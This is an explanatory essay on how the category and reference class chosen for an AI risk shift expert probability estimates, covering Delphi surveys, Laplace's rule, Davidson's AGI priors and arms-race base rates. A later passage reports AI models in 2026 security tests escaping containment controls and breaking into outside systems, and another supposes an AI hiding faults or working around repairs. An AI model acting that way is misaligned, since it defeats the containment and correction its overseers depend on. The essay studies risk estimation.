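# How the category an AI risk is filed under shapes expert probability estimates

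## What it means to file an AI risk under a category

Researchers, journalists and governments often ask experts how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. The experts answer with numbers such as 5% or 20%, which newspapers and legislators repeat. These numbers are judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate them, and a judgement of probability can depend on the description of the event. People describe the danger from AI as a software fault, a pandemic, an arms race, a loss of control or the arrival of a new species. How much do experts' estimates change when only the description changes?

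### One event, three descriptions

Suppose that before the end of 2030, an AI agent (a program that works on a task over many steps and operates other software) disrupts the computer systems of several hospitals and their electricity supplier. At least 50 people die as a result.

An engineer could describe this as a software fault. The agent was supposed to install updates, but a defect in how it checked its work led it to shut down machines it should have left alone. A public-health official might see it as closer to a pandemic, because the disruption spread from one hospital's network to the next through shared connections, faster than anyone could isolate the affected systems. A security analyst might blame an arms race, because two companies were competing to release such agents and one cut its testing short.

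These accounts are compatible. A hurried company released a defective agent, and the damage spread. But each account puts the event under a different category, meaning the kind of thing someone takes a risk to be. The category may appear in the question, or the person answering may supply it unprompted.

### How an expert arrives at a number

An elicited probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely an event is, whereas a calculated probability comes from data, as when an insurer divides last year's house fires by the number of houses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, defines expert elicitation as formal methods for drawing out experts' judgements and combining them into probabilistic estimates. Participants said that a meaningful estimate needs people with both deep knowledge of a specialist field and enough understanding of how AI is developing,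 and that few people have both. This shortage would also affect estimates for the hospital event.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists a well-defined question among the requirements for every method, along with suitable experts, a review of the evidence and a record of the experts' reasons. The hospital event would first need a more precise definition to settle whether a ten-minute outage counts as disruption, whether a patient who dies a month later counts among the 50, and whether the agent must have acted without anyone ordering it to do harm.

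Once a risk is filed, experts put numbers on it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which experts first make their estimates alone, giving a best guess and an uncertainty interval for each. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. For each kind of AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and the points on the top level gave the probability of a catastrophe within five years. By deaths alone, the hospital event would fall on the middle level, which covers 1 to 99 casualties, while the top level starts at a million deaths.

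A group's answers still have to be summarized. Suppose five experts put the hospital event at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted, is 5%. The mean, which is their sum divided by five, is 15.6%. If the last expert had said 20%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would not change. Real surveys have this lopsided shape. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one of the survey's 2023 questions about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. So a category that alarms only a few experts can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

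### Five ways a category can move the number

A category affects an estimate most directly through the past cases it brings to mind. A forecaster who thinks "software fault" will look back over computer outages and ask how many killed 50 people, while one who thinks "pandemic" will look back over disease outbreaks, where 50 deaths is a small toll. Each collection is a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the event, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred within it. In the blog post *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Gold (2026) objects that epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare during the COVID debates, while AI extinction has "nothing comparable". The objection is strong for extinction, where any base rate has to come from some other kind of event, but weaker for the hospital event, because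 hospitals and power companies have had many ordinary failures. Saeri and colleagues note a similar divide in the Delphi panel, saying that precedents can partly anchor estimates for a risk such as cybercrime and that their experts disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

A category also suggests a causal story. In an arms race, each side expects the other to move first, so both cut testing and ignore warnings. The Delphi experts read a description of "competitive dynamics" that contains this story, in which developers race for advantage and so raise the risk that they release "unsafe and error-prone systems". In the usual story of a software fault, somebody finds the bug and fixes it. An expert who can picture every step to disaster may find the disaster more likely, even though each added step is one more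 thing that has to happen.

An expert may also overlook possibilities that the label doesn't bring to mind. The probability of the hospital event should include every way it could happen, but an expert thinking about faults will consider defects and wrong settings, and may forget that criminals could hijack the agent. Broad labels can cause the same problem. A September 2026 news article, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems slipping out of human control. Anyone who hears "doom" and thinks only of systems escaping control has left out part of the probability.

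Categories also differ in which probabilities seem normal. Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Two experts with much the same view of what will happen could therefore give different estimates for the hospital event. One who is used to engineering safety, where people worry about failures far rarer than one in a thousand, might say 1% and consider it alarming. Another who thinks in terms of great-power rivalry might say 10% and consider it moderate.

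Finally, a category can change which events count. If criminals order the agent to attack the hospitals, "software fault" seems to exclude the result and "AI-enabled disaster" seems to include it. Risks were also hard to sort in the Delphi study, which used 24 categories. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and Saeri and colleagues concede that some risks overlap although their scheme "forced distinct labels". The panel's mean probability of catastrophe was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. This gap can't be attributed to the labels, because the two categories cover different events and, since experts rated only the risks they knew about, different people supplied the numbers.

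### Telling a framing effect from a reasonable change of mind

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same event differently. E stands for the hospital event, with its deadline and death toll fixed, and I stands for everything an expert knows. The expert estimates P(E | I), the probability of E given I. If a new description changes neither E nor I, a consistent expert gives the same estimate, and any systematic difference between estimates is a framing effect.

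Often the new description does change one of them. The question "How likely is it that a race between AI companies leads to these deaths?" is about E together with a particular cause, R. The probability of E and R together cannot exceed the probability of E, because the deaths occur in every history in which the race leads to them. An expert can therefore consistently answer 4% to the question about E alone and 1% to the question about the race, but the reverse would be inconsistent.

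The description may instead give the expert new information. If the question mentions that the company skipped its safety tests, an expert should revise their estimate only if they did not already know this. Cases where the wording only hints at new information are harder. For example, a respondent may take the word "pandemic" as a sign that whoever wrote the question has evidence of spread.

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The forecasts were decades apart. Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect only "insofar as" both questions refer to the same event. They give two reasons why the questions might not: the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable, and the occupation question followed a series of questions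 about particular jobs. Every comparison between AI categories needs the same caution, because two categories may not cover the same event.

Suppose a researcher splits a large group of experts at random and gives each part one of the three descriptions of the hospital event, with identical facts. If the medians were 3%, 4% and 3%, and the means were also close, the group's belief would look robust to the category. Medians of 1%, 4% and 15% would suggest that the category had a large effect on the estimates. A robust belief should also change when the event in question changes, falling if the event must involve a race between companies and rising if the threshold drops from 50 deaths to 5. An expert who answers 10% to every question is unaffected by framing, but those answers are uninformative. Even estimates that pass both tests can be wrong.

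### The categories in public use

In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to count preventing extinction by AI among its priorities, together with large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The statement is about priorities and gives no probability. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Pandemics and nuclear war also give forecasters very different evidence, because pandemics have happened many times and can be counted, while there has not yet been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

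*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Researchers use that history as a source of vocabulary for strategic rivalry, as a warning about policies that failed, and as licence to discuss ambitious schemes such as international control of key resources. Hatz does not list estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe among these uses. The review is also relevant to the arms-race description of the hospital event. Scholars in this literature mostly reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole, because they see AI as a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy and not as a weapon, but they accept that military uses of AI could set off a real arms race.

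In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, agreed with the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that other scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Axios listed Hubinger's figure alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction and a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". These estimates belong to different categories of risk, because Hubinger's has a ten-year deadline and Amodei's includes outcomes short of extinction.

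The same week, people also disagreed about how to classify incidents that had already happened. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models during tests. Hall wrote in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon and Hubinger saw such incidents as early signs of a catastrophe, while others saw a faster version of an old computer-security problem. Anthropic at first attributed its incidents more to operational failures than to the models' aims and conduct, but in September it stressed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. It had found a fourth incident by then, so new information may explain some of the change.

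### What experiments on experts exist

Searches have found no published experiment that randomly assigns analogies like these to AI experts and then elicits probabilities. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four texts: an argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news story that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Opinion shifted slightly toward concern, but the differences between texts were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that experts' opinions are firm, because only 87 people continued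 past the reading, about 22 per text, and a moderate effect could easily be missed in groups that small. The texts also differed in their arguments as well as their categories, and the survey measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer to changing only the description. Participants were randomly assigned to read about an AI system in language that either did or did not liken it to a person. However, the experiment measured public attitudes, and experts may respond differently.

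ESPAI has the right people and the right measure, since it collected probabilities from randomly chosen groups of AI researchers who were given different wordings. One of its extinction questions named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to that question was 10%, compared with 5% for the wording without that cause. But none of the wordings likened AI to a pandemic or an arms race.

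## How the past cases chosen for comparison set the starting probability

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people estimating the probability of one usually start from the record of something else. Psychologists and planners have developed a procedure for using such records well, mostly by working on more ordinary problems such as late school courses and over-budget railways. It works best when there are many past cases and they are clearly similar. With AI, much of the disagreement is about which past cases to use.

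### From past cases to a forecast

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgement and decision making. He asked each member to write down how many months a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

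*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses this story, reprinted in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, to distinguish two ways of forecasting. The inside view starts from the project's plan, its staff and the obstacles they can foresee. The outside view sets those details aside at first and looks at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique and so neglect past statistics, as the curriculum expert did, who knew the statistics but did not use them until somebody asked.

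Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects. It must be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

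Flyvbjerg's paper examines a planned tram line in Edinburgh. In his data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. If a hypothetical tram line has a budget of £100 million, a planner who classes it with railways should expect it to cost about £145million. A planner who classes it with roads, because trams run along streets, should expect about £120 million. Their estimates differ by about £25 million before either has looked at the project's drawings or contractor.

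In the third step, the forecaster adjusts the average for the details of the case. Kahneman, in a passage published in McKinsey Quarterly, uses the example of guessing a woman's height. The guess should start from the average for women in her city and rise if her son plays centre for his high school basketball team. How far to raise it is a judgement, and people tend to raise it too far. Flyvbjerg therefore describes the method as pulling the forecaster's own best guess back toward the average of the class. If the tram's planner privately expects an overrun of 10% and gives that estimate and the railway record equal weight, the forecast becomes about 27%. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides the procedure into five steps, the last two of which correct the intuitive estimate. It also acknowledges that finding the right class "involves both art and science".

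The method has some experimental support. Flyvbjerg recounts a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the other students in their subject. Another group first had to consider the comparison group by answering questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. Their average expectation was 20% lower, though they were still overconfident.

Flyvbjerg also names two limits that matter a great deal for AI. A suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Because the outside view relies on past cases, it may also miss extreme outcomes without precedent.

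### One event, many classes

Philosophers call the difficulty with the first step the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek defines it as arising because we can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers often treat the problem as a fatal objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability face their own variants of the problem. These include versions of subjectivism, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So an expert can't avoid the problem by saying that an estimate is only personal.

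The hospital event from the previous section, with its 50 deaths and disrupted power supply, shows how it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records contain 10,000 serious computer outages at hospitals, and that one of them killed 50 people. The base rate is 0.01%. Suppose also that only 20 of these outages spread to several hospitals and to the power supply, and that the deadly one was among them. Now the base rate is 5%, or 500 times higher. Both frequencies are correct and both classes would contain the new disruption. (Either figure is the chance of mass deaths once an outage has begun, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how likely an agent is to cause one.)

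The cases in the narrower class resemble the event more closely, but there are only 20 of them, and one misrecorded death toll would be enough to cut the base rate to zero. Narrowing the class further, to outages that an AI agent caused, might leave no cases. A forecaster has to balance close resemblance against having enough cases, and no formula determines the right balance.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when an analyst predicts many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. If so, they cannot solve it for an AI catastrophe before 2100, which is an individual case.

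### Laplace's rule and the choice of what to count

When an event has never happened, its base rate is zero, but few people want to conclude that it is impossible. A common solution is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible value of the event's chance per trial as equally likely, and then updates on the record. In effect, it adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After n real trials without the event, the rule gives it a 1/(n+2) chance of happening on the next trial.

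For several trials in a row, multiply the chances that nothing happens:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one occurrence in the next m trials is what remains:

m/(n+m+1)

Two forecasters could apply this to AI in different ways. One counts technologies. Suppose 20 earlier technologies transformed society, none ended in a global catastrophe, and AI is the next. With n = 20 and m = 1, the answer is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The other counts years. AI research has gone on for 70 years without a catastrophe, and 74 years remain until 2100. With n = 70 and m = 74, the answer is 74/145, or about 51%.

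These figures illustrate the rule and do not estimate the risk. Both forecasters used the same formula and neither disputes the other's facts, but the first treats AI as a single gamble and the second as one gamble a year. The second count is weak because it treats 1960 as a year in which AI could have destroyed civilisation but didn't. It also implies that a forecaster in 1956, with no years yet on record, should have put the chance of catastrophe in the first year at one half.

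The estimate from Laplace's rule depends partly on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists studying a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One counts a single quiet decade and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other counts ten quiet years and gets 10/21, or 48%. Finer divisions bring the answer closer to 50%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that does not depend on the unit. After a time T without the event, the chance that it does not occur for a further time t is 1/(1 + t/T). For 70 years of AI research and 74 more to come, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 74/144, which is still 51%. The formula resolves the seismologists' disagreement but not the gap between 4.5% and 51%, which comes from counting different things.

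The gap is even wider in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that applies Laplace's rule to the chance that some new technology wipes out humanity in the next century. It borrows an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each discovery is a ball drawn from an urn and a black ball means extinction. Humanity has drawn no black balls so far, so the estimate depends on how the draws are counted. If humanity has drawn one ball a year since the agricultural revolution, about 10,000 years ago, the estimate is 1%. If the drawing began about 250 years ago, it is 28%. If each year lived by each person since 1750 counts as a draw, so that larger populations draw faster, it is 62%, and if each billion dollars of economic output counts, it is 90%.

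Commenters on the post raised two objections that would move the estimate in opposite directions. The first is that nobody survives extinction to record it, so forecasters would find no extinctions in their own past however high the risk had been. That makes the record weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The second is that Laplace's rule treats any event as certain to happen eventually, even an impossible one. A forecaster who thinks extinction may be impossible should therefore give a lower probability than the rule does.

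### Varying the class in the open

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, openly shows the arbitrariness in choosing past cases for comparison. The report forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson begins with Laplace's rule. The 64 years from 1956, when the field began, to 2020 passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036.

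Davidson rejects this figure, because the same rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast. The remedy is to replace Laplace's opening 50% with a lower number, the first-trial probability, and to choose that number by looking at reference classes. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior: a starting probability that includes a little knowledge about how hard such projects are, but nothing about how close researchers have come. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, and the other settings stay as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is

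m/(N+n+m−1)

Setting N to 2 reproduces Laplace's rule, while Davidson's central choice of 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Changing this one assumption about the difficulty of the task, before considering any evidence from AI itself, reduces the forecast from 20% to 4%.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N. The right-hand column below follows from the formula.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
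|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | from 1/3000 (lower bound) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.5% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6.4% |

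Of the four reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data. Researchers counted how long conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in the next year. Yet Davidson considers this class the least informative, doubting that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The class Davidson considers most relevant has weaker data. It relies on a list of 11 successful technologies, with a median of 75 years to completion, and the list is biased because it leaves out failures.

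The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Under central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI. The last two estimates are higher because Davidson expected research staff and computing power to grow quickly, which puts more trials in the same 16 years. The start date can make little difference. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 leaves the estimate at 1.5%, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure.

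Davidson averaged the versions to get about 8%, and reported choosing the weights by intuition. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. A reader who disagrees can change an input and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible when an expert gives only a figure such as "10%".

The report is more a guide to method than a source of risk estimates. It deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems have become, which many people consider the main evidence. It also forecasts when AGI will arrive, not whether its arrival will go badly. The probability of a catastrophe from AGI is the probability that AGI arrives multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. The report uses unsolved conjectures and past inventions to estimate only the first of these.

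### Base rates for a fault, a pandemic and an arms race

Each of the three descriptions of the hospital event suggests a class of past cases for comparison. These classes shift the estimate in different directions, and the direction can depend on how large a harm the question specifies.

Everyone who works with computers has experienced software faults. Operators repair most of them within hours or days, and very few kill anybody. Someone who files AI risk under software faults will therefore expect small harms, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, which will certainly happen somewhere this year. They will also find 50 deaths unlikely and a million deaths absurd. But these low estimates assume that people can repair AI faults as they repaired past ones, when they noticed the fault, could switch the system off, and faced no further trouble from it while they worked. If an AI system might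 hide a fault or work around the repair, ordinary outages come from a different process, and a million more of them would not improve the estimate. Past software faults can therefore show how often small failures happen but are a poor guide to whether one can grow without limit.

Software faults are also hard to reduce to a single rate. A forecaster could divide the number of deadly failures by the number of outages, programs in use or years. These give very different results, and only the yearly rate converts directly into a chance "by 2030".

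Past pandemics can be used to estimate a yearly rate. Sevilla and Erdil cite a Wikipedia list of epidemics that includes three that killed more than 3% of the world's population, the earliest in the 2nd century. Today, 3% would be roughly 250 million people. For a record that begins with the first known case, their recommended formula puts the chance of no such pandemic in the next t years at (1 + t/T)^−S, where T is the number of years since the first case and S is the number of cases. If the first was 1,850 years ago, the chance of none in the 74 years to 2100 is 1.04^−3, or 89%, so the chance of at least one is 11%. A version of their method that doesn't add an imaginary extra case gives 7.5%.

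A forecaster who compares an AI risk to pandemics starts from a set of cases in which 50 deaths is a tiny toll and hundreds of millions of deaths is a rare but real outcome. Compared with starting from software faults, this raises the estimate most for extreme harms. It raises the estimate for extinction much less, because none of the three pandemics caused it, so the forecaster again has to rely on Laplace's rule or something like it.

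Applying the 11% to AI would also require assuming that dangerous AI systems will appear as often as dangerous germs. The analogy doesn't support that assumption because it is based on how fast both could spread, whereas the 11% measures how often a sufficiently deadly germ has appeared and spread across the world.

For arms races, researchers have disagreed about the base rate itself. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace counted how many serious disputes between countries ended in war. He measured arms races by multiplying the two sides' rates of military growth, so his index was high only when both were arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) led to war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes (4%).

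Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the index and how Wallace coded the disputes, and tried to replicate the result with disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970. In Diehl's counts, as reproduced in the blog post *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race led to war (23%), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

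The base rate of war after an arms race thus fell from 82% to 23% because of changes in which disputes counted and how fast both sides had to be arming. Part of the disagreement was over how to treat pairs of countries that fought each other in the world wars. *simple tests for arms races war* treats Susan Sample's 1997 study as the closest thing to a settlement: across many combinations of data sets, arms races do go with a higher chance of war, though Wallace's original conclusions were far too strong.

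An expert who calls AI development an arms race will start with a very high probability if they remember Wallace's study, and about a quarter if they remember Diehl's. Both figures are the chance of war once two countries already have a serious dispute, so the data leave out arms races that never led to one. The studies also count wars, whereas in most stories about AI a race leads to disaster because somebody skips the safety tests, which the data don't cover. The figures are more relevant to a narrower worry, that rivalry over military AI could contribute to a war between great powers. Using these cases raises the estimate for that outcome, and also for extreme harm, since they include the most destructive wars in history. They are almost no help in estimating the chance of something the size of the hospital event, because the studies didn't record small accidents along the way.

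### Do comparison classes make forecasts more accurate?

Forecasters who look up base rates tend to do well on questions about world politics with a deadline a few months off. The best-known evidence, reviewed in Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Over four years and about 500 questions, such as whether the president of Tunisia would flee the country within six months, the Good Judgment Project clearly beat the other teams. It selected its best forecasters, trained people, put them in teams and combined their answers with an algorithm. The training took about an hour and included how to use base rates. As in Flyvbjerg's procedure, the superforecasters, who were the top 2% of participants, broke questions into smaller ones, researched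 how often similar events had happened, and then adjusted for the particular case.

It is hard to say how much of the success came from the comparison classes, because the training also covered calibration, updating on new evidence and common biases. The habits of superforecasters are even weaker evidence, because people who look up base rates may also be more numerate and persistent, and Paal lists both as traits of superforecasters.

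A later tournament, run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment from 2017, collected forecasts from 1,375 people on 240 questions, with an average horizon of 521 days. Its best forecasters did about as well as the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters had done with their first answers, although the Norwegians had no training and no teams. Paal concludes that the tournament did not corroborate the effect of training. Measuring that effect would require a trained group and an untrained one answering the same questions, so the result isn't strong evidence against training. But it does suggest that talented people discover similar methods on their own, and Paal reports that the most accurate Norwegians tended to use them.

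The larger doubt is whether any of this applies to a catastrophe that may be decades away. Questions in the American tournament typically had an answer within about 100 days. In earlier research by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, experts' judgements on similar questions were close to random guessing when they looked more than five years ahead. Short-term questions also have good comparison classes. For example, many presidents have faced uprisings, and some fled. A forecaster who picks a bad class for such a question finds out within the year and can pick a better one next time, but nobody has had that practice with AI catastrophes.

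### The objection that no class fits

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a trusted theory, or personal judgement backed by a good forecasting record. They say all three fail for human extinction from AI.

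Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how well past cases can be used to estimate their probability. A coin toss is at one end. Car accidents come next, since an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the past data chosen, which is accurate enough for the insurer's business. Political events are further along. Tetlock had argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, belonged to several usable classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but place extinction from AI much further along the spectrum. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons bears on the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone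 will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

No recorded asteroid impact has come close to ending humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance of one that would from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, because they understand the physical relationship by which frequency falls as size increases. Software has also had thousands of small failures, but no known relationship connects the frequency of outages to the frequency of catastrophes.

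A good track record doesn't justify relying on a forecaster's personal judgement either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. With the usual scoring rules, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Someone with an excellent record on elections might therefore exaggerate every remote danger ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell. Underestimates can damage a forecaster's score much more. Under one common rule, the penalty is infinite if an event happens after the forecaster gave it zero probability. So an unsure forecaster who cares about the score has a reason to give higher estimates.

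They conclude from this that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to private decision makers using it. But they argue that a state that imposes burdens on people, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation, and that an expert's estimate of 10% isn't an adequate one.

One reply is that if no class of past cases supports 10%, none supports one in a million either, and a government that sets the estimates aside and does nothing has in practice acted on a very low one. *A toy model for technological existential risk* concludes more modestly, from its spread of 1% to 90%, that the absence of disaster so far is no ground for confidence that future technologies are safe. This reply seems right, and it defeats the inference from "we can't estimate it" to "we can ignore it", but it does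 not restore any particular number. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that the same reasoning would have governments preparing for an alien invasion. The reply supports policies that would be worthwhile across the whole range of plausible estimates, but it does not justify a measure that makes sense at 10% and not at 1%.

Forecasters can also combine several classes instead of defending one. In an interview transcribed in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman guesses that Flyvbjerg would advise picking more than one class and looking at the statistics of all of them. Davidson makes the same case for AGI, hoping that many weak arguments from different classes may together narrow the range. Combining helps when the classes err in different ways, but somebody still has to judge how much weight each one gets. The two earlier answers from Laplace's rule, 4.5%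 and 51%, average 28% with equal weights but 9% if the lower answer gets nine-tenths of the weight. Averaging also can't account for the feature that makes AI dangerous if every available class lacks it.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the event. Their argument is very strong for extinction but weaker for the hospital event, which could result from an ordinary failure made worse by an agent's speed and reach. It has also weakened somewhat for the first steps toward a loss of control, because the break-ins during tests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are a small class of real cases. These cases can inform an estimate of how often containment fails, but not yet of how often such a failure ends in mass deaths, because none has.

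The phrase "outside view" tends to hide these differences. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has complained that people use it loosely, and LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that its possible meaning has expanded beyond an estimate from a class of similar cases. The loose use matters because the phrase carries some authority, which comes from forecasts that Flyvbjerg based on records of finished railways and roads. A single analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, or a feeling that predictions of doom usually fail, has no such record behind it. An expert who says "on the outside view, it's 1%" might be reporting a count or a hunch, and asking which cases the expert counted and how many ended badly will usually show which.

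## Experiments that change the analogy or the label

Forecasters who look for past cases choose their own comparisons, but often somebody else supplies one, as when a headline puts AI on the same scale as nuclear war. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors for AI, argues that analogies can strongly affect how the world responds to a new technology, from its early development to the laws that govern it. Experiments can isolate the part of that claim that concerns probabilities. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same case with different comparisons and see whether their answers differ. Psychologists and political scientists have done this many times for crime and foreign policy and a few times for AI, mostly with students or members of the public.

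### How features carry over from a familiar case

The usual explanation of how an analogy could change a forecast has three steps, which Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, take from research on analogical reasoning. A person recalls a familiar case, matches parts of it to the new one, and then infers that the new case shares other features of the old one that nobody has yet observed in it. In a prediction, the feature that carries over is the outcome:

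- Situation X led to outcome Y.
- The present situation is like X.
- So the present situation will lead to something like Y.

In the hospital event from the first section, an AI agent disrupts several hospitals and their power supply. Someone who hears this called a pandemic can match hospitals to patients and shared network connections to physical contact. They may infer that the disruption will spread faster as more hospitals are affected, that early isolation would stop it, and that a second wave will follow. The first two inferences have some basis in how the networks are connected. The third comes entirely from the history of disease, but it may feel just as natural.

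If analogies work this way, the forecast should follow the causal lesson of the old case, not just its positive or negative tone. The effect should be stronger in people who think the two cases are alike, and in people who know little about the new case and so have less other information to use. Ghilani and colleagues tested all of these predictions, but the best-known experiments came earlier and measured something other than probability.

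### Football players and an invented crisis

Gilovich (1981), *Seeing the past in the present*, reports one of the earliest of these experiments and one of the few with professionals. In it, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented college players. They gave higher marks to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In a third study, irrelevant similarities to past events influenced how 42 political science students recommended resolving an invented international crisis.

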